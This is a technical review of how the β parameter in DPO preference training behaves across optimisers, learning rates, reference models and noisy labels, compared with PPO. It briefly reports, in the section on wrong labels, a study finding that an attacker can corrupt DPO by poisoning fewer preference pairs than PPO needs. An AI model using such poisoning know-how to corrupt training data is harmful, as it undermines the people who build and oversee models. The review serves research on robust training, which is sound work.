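On UltraFeedback, a run with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 1e-3 ended with a validation loss of 0.5210, and a run with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate ended at 0.5219. Their KL divergences were 0.81 and 0.28 nats per token, and the second run's length-controlled win rate was about 14 points higher. On HelpSteer3, two runs with nearly equal losses differed about tenfold in KL divergence. Losses matched less closely on the Anthropic conversations, which have noisier labels. Validation losses there differed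 by up to 0.03, and training losses did not converge to the same value.

So a developer can't use the loss to choose β, but can compare the margin itself, the KL divergence measured on generated text, or a loss computed with the same fixed β for every run. Kruzhilov used a fixed-β loss, with β set to 1 and the reference model left out. All three measures are comparable across runs, but none replaces a test of the model's answers.

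### Sweeps at one learning rate, and AdamW

Researchers often tune β by trying several values at a fixed learning rate. With SGD, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the margin needed to satisfy a label tenfold and also cuts the first steps to a tenth of their size. If the model gets worse, the cause could be too loose a constraint or too little training, which require opposite remedies.

To study the margin alone, researchers can scale the learning rate in inverse proportion to β. Kruzhilov's matched pairs use this adjustment, and in every pair the smaller β moved the policy further, with a KL divergence 2 to 10 times as large. The usual account of β is therefore correct when the step size is held constant. Testing several learning rates at each β would separate the two effects more fully, but it would multiply the number of runs.

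Feng and Yang illustrate the difficulty. They trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to recognise whether two questions mean the same thing. They chose a learning rate with β at 0.2, then kept it while testing β at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Accuracy was slightly lower at 0.1 and 0.5 than at 0.2, which they attribute to a weak preference signal at 0.1 and aggressive updates at 0.5. But the results differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and 0.2 had an advantage because the learning rate was chosen for it. The loss they give also has no reference model, so β can't control how far the trained model moves from one. This helps explain why they describe β as the strength of the signal.

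Most language-model training uses AdamW instead of SGD, and AdamW hides much of the multiplier's effect. For each parameter it keeps a running average of the gradient, m, and a running average of the squared gradient, v, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Multiplying every gradient by β multiplies both m and √v by β, so β cancels. It survives only through a small constant ε that prevents division by zero:

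step = −learning rate × m / ( √v + ε/β )

Here m and v are the averages for gradients with the factor β removed. Since ε is normally 10⁻⁸, the term ε/β matters only if β is tiny. Kruzhilov estimates that, at the start of training on UltraFeedback, β would have to fall to about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ to halve the step. For another model, Mamba-2, the figure was about 10⁻⁵. This matches experiments with AdamW, in which β = 0.001 trained normally, but with β at 10⁻⁶ or below the loss stayed near 0.69 and the policy stayed near the reference model through six passes. Nobody would choose values this small in practice, so the dead zone is mostly a theoretical concern with AdamW.

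However, AdamW does not cancel the β inside σ, so a small β still requires a large margin, and AdamW now takes full-sized steps towards it. A very small β should therefore make the policy go too far instead of stalling, and Dutulescu and colleagues found something like this. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on about 209,000 pairs, using an 8-bit version of AdamW at a learning rate of 1e-5, and tried seven values of β from 0.2 to 0.002. Standard DPO did best at around 0.02 and got sharply worse below that. At 0.002, the model lost almost all its ability on the benchmarks. That value is close to the one at which Kruzhilov's SGD runs peaked in KL divergence.

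The two experiments are not a controlled comparison of optimisers. Dutulescu and colleagues updated all the model's parameters instead of adapters, and used a learning rate 20 times that of the Zephyr recipe. They measured benchmark scores, not KL divergence, so the collapse doesn't prove that the policy moved further. A lower learning rate might have made the small values of β usable. The collapse also depended on which tokens the loss penalised. When they reduced the penalty on tokens in the rejected response that resembled good behaviour, β = 0.002 became the best setting in the sweep.

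The same β can therefore leave a model almost unchanged or ruin it, depending on the optimiser and learning rate, so a published β is of little use without those two details.

### A loss that separates the two roles

Kruzhilov proposes to remove the multiplier from the loss itself. The centred-softplus loss subtracts the starting value, log 2, from the DPO loss and divides the result by β:

loss = (1/β) × log( (1 + e^(−βΔ)) / 2 )

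Subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number doesn't change which policy minimises the loss. But the push on the margin is now σ(−βΔ), without the β in front, so it starts at 0.5 for every β. Putting this into the stopping model gives

Δ* = (1/β) × log( (1 − τ)/τ )

which always grows as β falls, with no dead zone and no peak.

The new loss also starts at zero for every β and reflects the size of the margin. For the two policies that both had a DPO loss of 0.313, the new loss is −38 at β = 0.01 and −19 at β = 0.02. In a three-pass version of the UltraFeedback comparison, where the standard training losses overlapped, the new losses ended at −17.5 and −9.0.

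As β approaches zero, the standard DPO loss becomes a constant, log 2, so the model learns nothing from it. The centred loss becomes −Δ/2, which keeps falling at the same rate as the margin Δ widens, however wide it already is. Kruzhilov also trained with this limiting loss and found it less stable than any run with a positive β.

The proposal makes DPO easier to tune but is not intended to produce better models. With SGD, training on the centred loss with the learning rate multiplied by β takes the same steps as standard DPO, apart from numerical error. Over eight pairs of runs on HelpSteer3, the length-controlled win rates were 54.7% for standard DPO and 55.5% for the centred loss, a difference that chance could easily explain. Developers who already tune the learning rate for each β would gain only a more readable loss curve. The same is largely true of those who use AdamW at ordinary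 values of β, because AdamW already cancels the factor that the centred loss removes.

After a switch to the centred loss at β = 0.1, an SGD learning rate that worked with standard DPO would be ten times too high. The centred loss depends on the same margin Δ, so it does nothing to stop the chosen response from becoming less likely. Kruzhilov tested it only with LoRA, on four models of up to 4 billion parameters, so its behaviour in larger models and full fine-tuning is unknown.

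Many DPO variants also multiply the gradient by β, but IPO's first gradient is divided by it. At a margin of zero, the slope of IPO's squared-error loss is 1/β, so lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 makes that gradient ten times larger. A team that switches from DPO to IPO with the same learning rate and β may therefore get very different step sizes, especially with SGD.

### How β works in PPO

β controls the policy more directly in PPO than in DPO, because PPO applies the KL penalty to whatever the policy generates, including responses unlike anything in the preference data. DPO computes its log-ratios only for the two responses in each preference pair, so its loss doesn't penalize changes to responses outside those pairs, whatever the value of β.

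The PPO penalty can also pull the policy back toward the reference model. Suppose a response scores 1 point above the average for its prompt, but has gained 15 nats of log-probability relative to the reference model. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 1.5 points, more than the extra reward. Unless the alternatives carry similar penalties, PPO will make the response less likely. In DPO, the loss on a pair with a single label never favors a narrower margin, however wide the margin already is.

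If β were zero, PPO would still learn from the reward model, but nothing in its objective would keep it near the reference model. Standard DPO would learn nothing, because its gradient would be zero. In PPO, β multiplies only the penalty, so changing it shifts the balance between the penalty and the reward. AdamW can't cancel this shift, because it removes only a factor common to the whole gradient.

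The β values in PPO and DPO are not interchangeable either. In PPO, the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward changes the best policy in the same way as halving β, so normalising the rewards also changes the effect of β. DPO has no separate rewards to rescale, but its β includes an assumption about how noisy the judgments are. Kruzhilov shows that it equals λ/s, where λ is the KL coefficient in the shared objective and s measures that noise. The usual derivation sets s to 1, but if the judges are twice as noisy, a KL coefficient of 0.1 corresponds to a DPO β of 0.05. Preference data reveal only the ratio, so a sweep over DPO's β can't distinguish a weaker KL penalty from noisier judges.

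PPO's code can estimate KL divergence from the reference model at every step, so developers can set a target for it, as Rafailov and colleagues did with film reviews. In DPO, the divergence depends on β, the learning rate and the number of steps.

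## How much results change when β changes

Researchers who vary only β in DPO training report everything from no measurable effect to a model that writes gibberish. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the range of values they test. Results usually change little between about 0.05 and 0.5, and the largest effects come from values below that range. When results barely change across a range, every value in it may work, or the model may learn little at any of them.

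### Mistral, Tülu 2 and Qwen2

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, varied β for two 7-billion-parameter chat models, starting from the SFT versions of Zephyr (built on Mistral 7B) and Tülu 2. They trained both on UltraFeedback with the Zephyr recipe, and later repeated the experiment with the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. The scores below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own.

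| β | Mistral 7B | Tülu 2 7B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 7.6% | 8.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 9.4% | 4.8% |
| 0.05 | 13.3% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 10.5% | 5.9% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | broken text | 5.5% |
| 0.001 | – | – | broken text |

The original Zephyr and Tülu 2 models both used β = 0.1. Both 7-billion-parameter models did better with lower values, but their performance fell steeply once β was too low. Tülu 2 did best at 0.02. At 0.01 it was worse than before DPO, and at 0.005 it could not write usable text. At 0.1 it still had about half of the improvement over SFT that it had at 0.02.

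The smaller differences in the table are uncertain. AlpacaEval 2 has about 800 prompts, so a win rate of 16% has a margin of error of up to about 2.5 points, and the table gives only one result per setting. Mistral scores 2.2 points higher at β = 0.01 than at 0.1. Qwen2's scores follow no clear pattern and span only 1.1 points, so 0.02 may appear best by chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the broken models.

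The choice of β also affected which method seemed better. ORPO, a related method that needs no reference model, had scored 14.7% in a comparable setting, which beat the published Zephyr model's 13.4% but not DPO at β = 0.01.

### What a low β does to individual tokens

To find the reason, Liu and colleagues checked how often the models gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Before DPO, the Mistral model did so in only 43.5% of validation pairs. After DPO, the share rose to 49.5% at β = 0.1, 60.5% at 0.01 and 70.4% at 0.005.

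A lower β helps the policy rank pairs correctly because the margin Δ measures change from the reference model. If the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 40 nats higher than the chosen one, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once Δ passes 40. By then, the gradient weight on that pair has fallen to about 4% of its starting value at β = 0.1, but only to 80% at β = 0.01. But ranking pairs correctly did not guarantee good answers. The Mistral model ranked pairs best at β = 0.005, where its win rate was lowest.

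The researchers then measured how much DPO had changed the average log-probability of each token in the vocabulary. A small share of tokens changed far more than the rest, and that share grew as β fell. A change of −10 in log-probability makes a token about 22,000 times less likely.

Among common tokens, the token that ends a response lost the most probability, and it lost more at lower β, so the models became less likely to stop. At β = 0.01, Mistral's answers were about 75% longer than those of its SFT version.

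β does not prevent such extremes because it applies to the whole response. A total change of 50 nats could be a quarter of a nat on each of 200 tokens, or 10 nats on each of five tokens, and the loss is the same. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extreme changes make the model unstable and partly explain its sensitivity to β. This is plausible, but they did not test whether limiting the changes would keep a low-β model from breaking.

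### How the reference model moves the best β

The best β also depended on the reference model. Liu and colleagues replaced the usual SFT reference with a stronger model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, while still training the original Mistral model. The best β rose from 0.01 to 1.0, and the win rate reached 20.3%. Tülu 2 also did best at a β of 1.0 with Llama 3 70B as the reference, although it gained less.

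A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model. This allows little improvement if the reference is the SFT model being trained, but it does little harm if the reference is a stronger model. When the reference was a Mistral model already trained with DPO, win rates stayed between 14.8% and 16.8% as β rose from 0.005 to 10.

A β of 0.1 is not safe in every set-up, because it can fail when the reference model is a poor match. Tülu 2 produced broken text at this value with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as its reference, although the same value worked with its own SFT model.

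### A larger drop with Llama 3

Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger effect at higher values of β. Their paper, *LSC-DPO*, proposes a method that adjusts β during training, but it also tests ordinary DPO at several values. They trained Llama 3 8B for one epoch on UltraFeedback with AdamW, a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 5e-7.

| β | Length-controlled win rate | Uncorrected win rate |
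|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 6.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.01 | 19.2% | 17.7% |
| 0.05 | 10.4% | 7.7% |
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| 0.3 | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| 0.8 | 6.6% | 3.9% |

Raising β from 0.01 to 0.05 removed about 70% of DPO's improvement over the SFT model, and at 0.8 no improvement was left. These differences are far larger than the test's sampling error.

Qu and colleagues link the decline to the gradient from each preference pair, which shrinks sooner when β is large. The lowest β in the sweep was 0.01, so the experiment doesn't show whether a lower value would have improved the results or broken the model.

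At β = 0.1, DPO improved Mistral's win rate by 6.5 points but Llama 3's by only 1.9, though both experiments used UltraFeedback and followed recipes with the same learning rate. One likely reason is that Mistral was trained for longer. Liu and colleagues trained it for three passes in batches of 32, or about 6,000 updates, compared with about 500 for Llama 3. Extra updates can keep widening the margin even after the gradient from each pair has shrunk. The base models also differ, so training length may explain only part of the gap.

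*Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, a Hugging Face project page, describes a broader sweep of DPO, IPO and KTO, a method that doesn't need paired responses. Hugging Face tested ten values of β for each method on two models, for a total of 60 runs at a fixed learning rate. Nine values were evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.9, and the researchers added 0.01 after finding that such a "tiny value" could be effective in some configurations. The grid has no values between 0.01 and 0.1, the range where the Llama 3 results changed most. In their slides, *Aligning LLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, Tunstall and Beeching recommend testing values from 0.01 to 1.0.

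### Sweeps that found small effects

Several papers from 2026 report that β made little difference. *DiffCoT* (2026) uses a DPO loss to train step-by-step reasoning. Its β sweep covers Qwen3-4B and Llama 3 8B on two sets of mathematics problems, SVAMP and the harder MATH-L4. The results for the two models are:

| β | First model, SVAMP | First model, MATH-L4 | Second model, SVAMP | Second model, MATH-L4 |
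|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 75.0% | 8.3% | 87.2% | 22.1% |
| 0.1 | 76.9% | 9.5% | 90.2% | 24.4% |
| 0.15 | 76.5% | 9.0% | 89.9% | 24.2% |
| 0.2 | 74.7% | 8.7% | 88.8% | 22.9% |

The largest difference is three points. The default β of 0.1 did best in all four columns, which suggests a real but small effect, though that value may have had an advantage if the researchers chose their other settings with β at 0.1. On MATH-L4, the model solved about a tenth fewer problems with β at 0.05 than at 0.1, so a small difference in points can still matter on a hard test.

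*Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) studies models that both answer questions about images and generate them. The experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, with a variant of DPO that balances the gradients from the two tasks, and averaged three seeds at each of four values of β from 0.05 to 0.5. Scores for question answering differed by about 0.02, with 0.1 slightly ahead and 0.5 slightly behind. The score for how well generated images matched their prompts did not change measurably at any β. But DPO had not improved this model's image generation in the first place, so that half of the result is weak evidence of robustness. (Image generators based on diffusion use a different DPO loss, built on errors in removing noise from an image, so their β values are on another scale.)

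The paraphrase experiment by Feng and Yang, in which accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, was also an easy case. They started DPO from their best SFT checkpoint, after nine passes, and trained on 283,000 examples, with the correct label as the chosen response and the wrong label as the rejected one. A model that only has to choose between two labels has few chances to produce rambling answers or fail to end them. Changing the learning rate also made little difference, which suggests that DPO had little left to improve.

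### Sweeps that reach very small values

Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, tested 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1 on three 7-billion-parameter models. Training used LoRA adapters, a learning rate of 5e-5 and 200 steps with four preference pairs each. Pollanen measured whether the model gave correct answers a higher log-probability than wrong ones on a few fixed questions, rather than judging written answers. A positive score means the model favored the correct answers on average.

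Qwen1.5-7B changed smoothly with β, while Llama 2 7B's logic score stayed negative throughout the range. Mistral 7B's logic score was negative at both ends of the range but positive at β values of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012. Pollanen compares this to a phase transition and argues that a coarse sweep could miss the narrow band of good values.

The evidence for a narrow band is weak. The logic score averages only three questions, and the positive values were at most +0.16. At β = 0.006, the scores of five runs that differed only in seed had a standard deviation of about 0.13. Within the supposed band, the score at 0.009 was −0.06. In another experiment, the average over five seeds at β = 0.010 was +0.29, compared with +0.04 in the main sweep. Differences between seeds could therefore produce much of the pattern. The larger changes are more convincing. Mistral's score for following a required format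 fell from +4.44 at 0.0005 to −0.62 at 0.001, far more than it varied between seeds at 0.006.

Pollanen also found that training at β = 0.02 and then at 0.01 gave worse logic scores than training at 0.01 alone, and concluded that a high β does lasting damage. But the two-stage runs had twice as many steps, and no run of the same length used 0.01 throughout, so longer training could equally explain the decline.

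Very small values of β worked well in an experiment on creative writing. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used online DPO, in which the policy writes two new stories for each prompt and a judge model picks the better one. The experiment tested β at 0.1, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002, with a learning rate of 1e-6. A separate, larger judge then compared the resulting models, which were rated with Elo, the system used to rank chess players. Peak ratings ranged from 357 to 1,122, with the highest at β = 0.002. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a lead that large would win about 99% of comparisons.

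Fresh data may explain why a β of 0.002 did not ruin these models. If a policy starts to write badly, the judge can rank better stories above its bad ones, whereas a fixed dataset doesn't provide this correction. But the larger judge is itself a trained model. Its choices matched the votes of Reddit readers on 79% of human-written story pairs, and Raychev and colleagues warn that this doesn't establish its reliability on stories by later policies. The best β could be higher if human readers judged the stories.

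### Why the sweeps disagree

The table below includes these sweeps and two others. Dutulescu and colleagues ran the Olmo 3 experiment described in the discussion of AdamW, and Xu and colleagues varied β in both DPO and PPO. The last column gives the lowest and highest results within each sweep, or the difference between them.

| Sweep | Model and data | β | Learning rate | Measure | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
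| Liu and colleagues | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 0.005–0.1 | 5e-7 | Length-controlled win rate | 12.4–16.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | Tülu 2 7B, UltraFeedback | 0.005–0.1 | 5e-7 | Length-controlled win rate | 7.9–10.5%, broken at 0.005 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2-1.5B, UltraFeedback | 0.001–0.1 | 5e-7 | Length-controlled win rate | 4.8–5.9%, broken at 0.001 |
| Qu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | 0.01–0.8 | 5e-7 | Length-controlled win rate | 6.6–19.2% |
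| Raychev and colleagues | Qwen3, new story pairs | 0.002–0.1 | 1e-6 | Peak Elo rating | 357–1,122 |
| Dutulescu and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B, 209,000 pairs | 0.002–0.2 | 1e-5 | Benchmark scores | Best near 0.02, collapse at 0.002 |
| Pollanen | Mistral 7B | 0.0005–0.1 | 5e-5 | Logic score | −0.65 to +0.16 |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Anthropic conversations | 0.05–0.2 | 1e-6 | Reward-model score | 0.597–0.611 |
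| Xu and colleagues | Code Llama 13B, APPS | 0.05–0.2 | 1e-6 | Problems solved | 12.0–12.6% |
| *DiffCoT* | Qwen3-4B and Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 0.05–0.2 | – | Accuracy | Up to 3 points |
| Feng and Yang | GPT-2, paraphrases | 0.1–0.5 | 5e-6 | Accuracy | Under 0.1 points |
| *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* | Janus-Pro-7B, images and text | 0.05–0.5 | – | Question-answering score | About 0.02 |

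The range of β tested explains the differences between papers more than any other factor. All the sweeps with small effects stayed between 0.05 and 0.5. Results in the UltraFeedback sweeps also changed fairly little in that range. Mistral and Tülu 2 moved by less than a point between 0.05 and 0.1, and Llama 3 lost about two points between 0.05 and 0.3. A paper that reports robustness from 0.05 to 0.2 therefore doesn't contradict one that reports a collapse at 0.005.

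Learning rates differ a hundredfold across the table, although the highest was for LoRA, which normally needs higher rates than full fine-tuning. Most of the sweeps used one learning rate for every β, so they identify the best β only for that rate. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, avoided this by testing at least six values of β with each of four learning rates, from 3e-7 to 1e-6, for DPO and seven related methods on summaries and general instructions. After this tuning, the other methods did about as well as DPO or worse, and many of the advantages over DPO claimed in earlier papers disappeared.

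Gorbatovski and colleagues also found that two methods without a β, ORPO and ASFT, improved when they added one. Leaving β out of those losses is equivalent to fixing it at 1. β values can't be compared directly between methods, because some methods average log-probabilities over the tokens in a response while DPO sums them. For two responses of 200 tokens each, a β of 2 applied to averages has the same effect as a β of 0.01 applied to sums.

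Researchers also choose different checkpoints to evaluate. Liu and colleagues saved the model every 500 steps and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. This can avoid using a model that got worse late in training, but validation loss doesn't reliably track answer quality. Raychev and colleagues report the highest rating a policy reached during training, which also doesn't show any later decline. In another of their experiments, a policy peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. If quality rises quickly and then drops at a low β, that β looks better when judged by the peak than by the final model.

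The choice of test may matter as much. Qu and colleagues tested Llama 3 models that another team had trained with DPO and seven related methods. They used Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The SFT model scored 26.4%, the DPO model scored 16.3%, and all the other preference-trained models also scored below the SFT model. DPO normally improves the same kind of model on AlpacaEval 2. Qu and colleagues did not vary β on Arena-Hard, but a larger β, which keeps the policy closer to the SFT model, could give better results on tests where DPO lowers the score. In Pollanen's sweep, Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics problems peaked at β = 0.02, outside the range where its logic score was positive.

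Most of these sweeps report one run at each β, so they can't separate small effects from differences between seeds. Data quality can also change which β works best.

### Too little learning and broken text

DPO can fail when β is too large or too small, but in different ways. When β is too large, a small margin is enough to fit each label, so the policy stays close to the reference model. The training run is wasted, but the developer still has a working model. The Llama 3 run at β = 0.8 fits this pattern because its win rate was within 0.2 points of the SFT model's, both with and without length correction.

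When β is too small, the policy can move so far from the reference model that it can no longer write coherent answers, as happened to Tülu 2 at β = 0.005. Longer answers and a less likely end token can be early warning signs. This failure is more serious because the final model may be useless, although an earlier checkpoint may still be good.

This seems to contradict Kruzhilov's SGD experiments, in which a very small β kept the policy close to the reference model. The results differ because a small β shrinks the steps with SGD but hardly at all with AdamW. The Zephyr recipe, which Liu and colleagues followed, normally uses AdamW.

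Learning can stop with AdamW too, but only at β values far below any in these sweeps. Progressively lowering β with AdamW should therefore improve answers at first, then possibly break the text, and eventually leave the model almost unchanged by training. The range where text breaks also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, since a short enough run can end before the damage occurs.

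### Whether PPO is less sensitive

Xu and colleagues varied β for both DPO and PPO on dialogue and code. They used the same measures as in their main comparison and averaged the APPS scores over all difficulty levels.

| | β = 0 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, dialogue | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.718 | 0.629 |
| DPO, dialogue | – | 0.609 | 0.611 | 0.597 |
| PPO, code | 13.0% | 14.1% | 15.1% | 14.9% |
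| DPO, code | – | 12.6% | 12.0% | 12.3% |

In dialogue, PPO was more sensitive than DPO to a larger β. Doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 removed nearly half of PPO's improvement over the SFT model, which scored 0.532, and less than a fifth of DPO's. PPO still scored higher at every β. It also did well at lower values, keeping more than 90% of its improvement with no KL penalty (β = 0). DPO has no result at β = 0 because its gradient would be zero.

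The results on code were different. The SFT model solved about 12.7% of the problems, averaged in the same way. Without the penalty, PPO lost most of its improvement, even though tests checked its programs, so it had no learned reward model to exploit. The penalty may therefore help PPO learn as well as protect it from errors in the reward. DPO's results barely changed with β, but all three were slightly below the SFT model's, so there was no improvement for a change in β to reduce. The result at 0.1 matches Xu and colleagues' result for iterative DPO, so these runs probably didn't use standard DPO.

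Xu and colleagues conclude that a β of 0.1 works well for both methods across tasks. That is reasonable for PPO, but for DPO on code, 0.1 did slightly worse than the other two values. Their DPO sweep also covers only a fourfold range, well above the values at which Tülu 2, also built on Llama 2 7B, got worse and then failed. So the table can't show that DPO is less sensitive than PPO in general.

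The same change in β is also not equivalent in DPO and PPO, because the effect of PPO's β depends on the scale of the rewards. A fairer test would lower and raise β until each method failed at both extremes, then compare quality at the KL divergence each run reached.

Other PPO experiments also provide evidence against treating PPO as less sensitive to β than DPO. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, lowering β did more harm with the smaller reward model than with the larger one, so a β that is safe for PPO with one reward model may be too low with another. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, two of the four smallest PPO models collapsed and the other two did not, although all four used the same β.

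## How data quality affects DPO, and whether PPO suffers less

Many papers describe DPO as more sensitive than PPO to the quality of preference data. *Elephant in the Room* (2024), a paper on reward models, gives the common reason that DPO takes its implicit reward straight from the preference pairs, so flaws in the pairs may affect the policy more directly. PPO also depends on the pairs, but only through a reward model, which may smooth out some flaws before they reach the policy.

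Preference data can be bad in at least four ways. Labels can be wrong, both responses in a pair can be poor, they can differ too much or too little, or they can be unlike anything the model would write. Each fault affects the DPO loss differently, and a reward model helps with some more than others.

### Wrong labels

A mislabeled pair pushes the policy in the wrong direction, and the push grows as the policy improves. Once the policy favors the better response by 20 nats at β = 0.1, a flipped pair has about seven times the gradient weight of a correctly labeled one. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, the flipped pairs then supply about 45% of the total gradient weight, and the policy's preference for the better response almost stops growing.

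To measure the damage, researchers flip some labels at random. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), DPO's accuracy at ranking pairs fell from 63.6% with the original labels to 55.2% with 40% of them flipped. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) followed the same procedure with Pythia-2.8B and the Anthropic conversations:

| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
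| DPO's ranking accuracy | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |

Flipping up to 20% of the labels made little difference here. Flipping 40% removed about half of DPO's gain in ranking accuracy over the 50% expected from guessing.

Written answers seem to suffer sooner. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared DPO models trained on UltraFeedback with some labels flipped against a DPO model trained on the original labels, using a reward model to judge their answers to 2,000 prompts. An equally good model would win 50% of the comparisons. Averaged over three seeds, DPO won 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped.

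Wrong labels affect PPO's reward model too, because it learns from the same labels as DPO with the same kind of loss. Randomly flipped labels shrink its reward gaps just as they shrink DPO's margins. However, many PPO implementations normalize rewards, which can undo the shrinkage if it is uniform, while a DPO user would have to lower β to get the same effect. The three experiments above compare DPO only with related methods, so they don't show whether PPO's performance would drop less.

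Deliberate corruption is a harder test, because an attacker can choose the labels that do the most damage. Pathmanathan and colleagues (2024) found that such an attacker could corrupt DPO by poisoning a smaller share of pairs than was needed to corrupt PPO.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Two variants of DPO build an assumed error rate ε into the loss. Write ℓ(Δ) for the ordinary DPO loss, −log σ(βΔ). Conservative DPO (cDPO) uses

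loss = (1 − ε) × ℓ(Δ) + ε × ℓ(−Δ)

As *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) explains, this replaces the target probability of 1 for each label with 1 − ε. The target margin is therefore finite even when a pair appears only once, which limits overfitting.

Robust DPO (rDPO), introduced in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), subtracts the second term instead of adding it:

loss = ( (1 − ε) × ℓ(Δ) − ε × ℓ(−Δ) ) / (1 − 2ε)

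On average, this recovers the loss on clean labels. A pair keeps its correct label with probability 1 − ε and gets the wrong one with probability ε. Averaging the numerator over both cases gives ((1 − ε)² − ε²) × ℓ(Δ), which equals (1 − 2ε) × ℓ(Δ), and dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves ℓ(Δ). However, the corrected loss is noisier. The paper proves that the error in the trained policy grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε).

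The table below gives the target margins at β = 0.1 for a comparison on which 95% of judges agree, assuming both variants use the true error rate.

| Labels flipped | DPO target | cDPO target | rDPO target | Error factor for rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29 | 29 | 29 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18 | 13 | 29 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 12 | 7 | 29 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 8 | 3 | 29 | 2.5 |
| 40% | 4 | 1 | 29 | 5.0 |

Flipped labels already shrink the target, and conservative DPO (cDPO) shrinks it again, which may explain its poor results. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, cDPO won 36.8% of comparisons on average over the three flip rates, compared with 40.7% for ordinary DPO and 45.3% for rDPO. Both cDPO and rDPO were given the true flip rate, which a developer would normally have to guess. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, cDPO's ranking accuracy was 63.5% with no flips and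 55.3% with 40% of labels flipped, nearly the same as DPO's.

One weakness of robust DPO (rDPO) is that its loss keeps pushing every pair's margin wider, however wide it already is. In ordinary DPO, the weight on a pair's gradient fades towards zero as the margin grows, but in rDPO it levels off at β × ε/(1 − 2ε). With ε at 0.3, that is 60% of its starting value. Only conflicting labels on similar pairs can balance this push, which makes early stopping more important.

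Other methods try to find the bad pairs instead of correcting for an average error rate. Dr. DPO, the method proposed in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, gives less weight to pairs that the policy fits badly. Its accuracy was 66.2% with no labels flipped and 58.8% with 40% of labels flipped, about three points above DPO in both cases. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* gives each pair its own weight and won between 53% and 55% of comparisons against clean-label DPO at every flip rate. Both methods beat DPO trained on the original labels, which suggests that those labels already contain errors, although the weighting may also help for other reasons.

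The correction in rDPO also works for training reward models, so a team using PPO can apply it too.

### Self-judged pairs and a larger β

Raising β is a simpler defence against noisy labels. Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) tested it in *Learning from Saturated Data*, which studies whether a model can still learn from questions it already answers correctly every time. They had Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction tuning, solve long sums eight times each and kept those it got right every time. The model then compared its own answers in pairs, and DPO trained it to prefer the answer that won most often over the one that won least often.

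These judgments were noisy. Their rank correlation with a much larger model's judgments averaged only 0.15, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers tested the trained models on 200 harder sums, with eight attempts at each.

| Training | Correct answers | Sums solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 51.5% |
| SFT | 14.6% | 51.0% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 5.1% | 26.0% |
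| DPO, β = 0.3 | 6.5% | 31.0% |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 8.8% | 38.0% |
| DPO, β = 2 | 12.8% | 52.0% |
| DPO, β = 5 | 13.6% | 53.0% |

DPO halved the model's accuracy at β = 0.1. At β = 5, it improved on the untrained model but still did worse than SFT. All five DPO runs used a learning rate of 5e-6 and four epochs, so β is the only listed setting that changed. The published sweep omits batch size, which ranged from 2 to 16 in the study, so it could also have differed between runs.

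Hiss and colleagues plausibly attribute the need for a large β to noisy pairs. At β = 0.1, a pair's gradient stays strong until its margin reaches about 30 nats, which is a large change to base on a nearly arbitrary judgment. At β = 5, the gradient fades after 0.6 nats. But the experiment doesn't repeat the sweep with reliable labels, so it can't separate noise from other causes, such as the small differences between correct answers. The result may also show only that this model did better the less DPO changed it.

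Another of their experiments did vary the quality of the judge. Before DPO, the model answered 67.8% of problems correctly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training on randomly ranked pairs left accuracy at 67.7%, while pairs the model judged itself raised it to 69.3% and pairs judged by a 30-billion-parameter model raised it to 75.5%. Random labels did almost no harm, as one would expect if their effects cancel out. But the researchers report the best configuration they found for each method, and a less carefully chosen one might have reduced accuracy.

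### Poor text in both responses

A preference label can be correct even when both responses are bad. DPO then raises the probability of a bad response relative to a worse one, and the loss contains no information about better answers.

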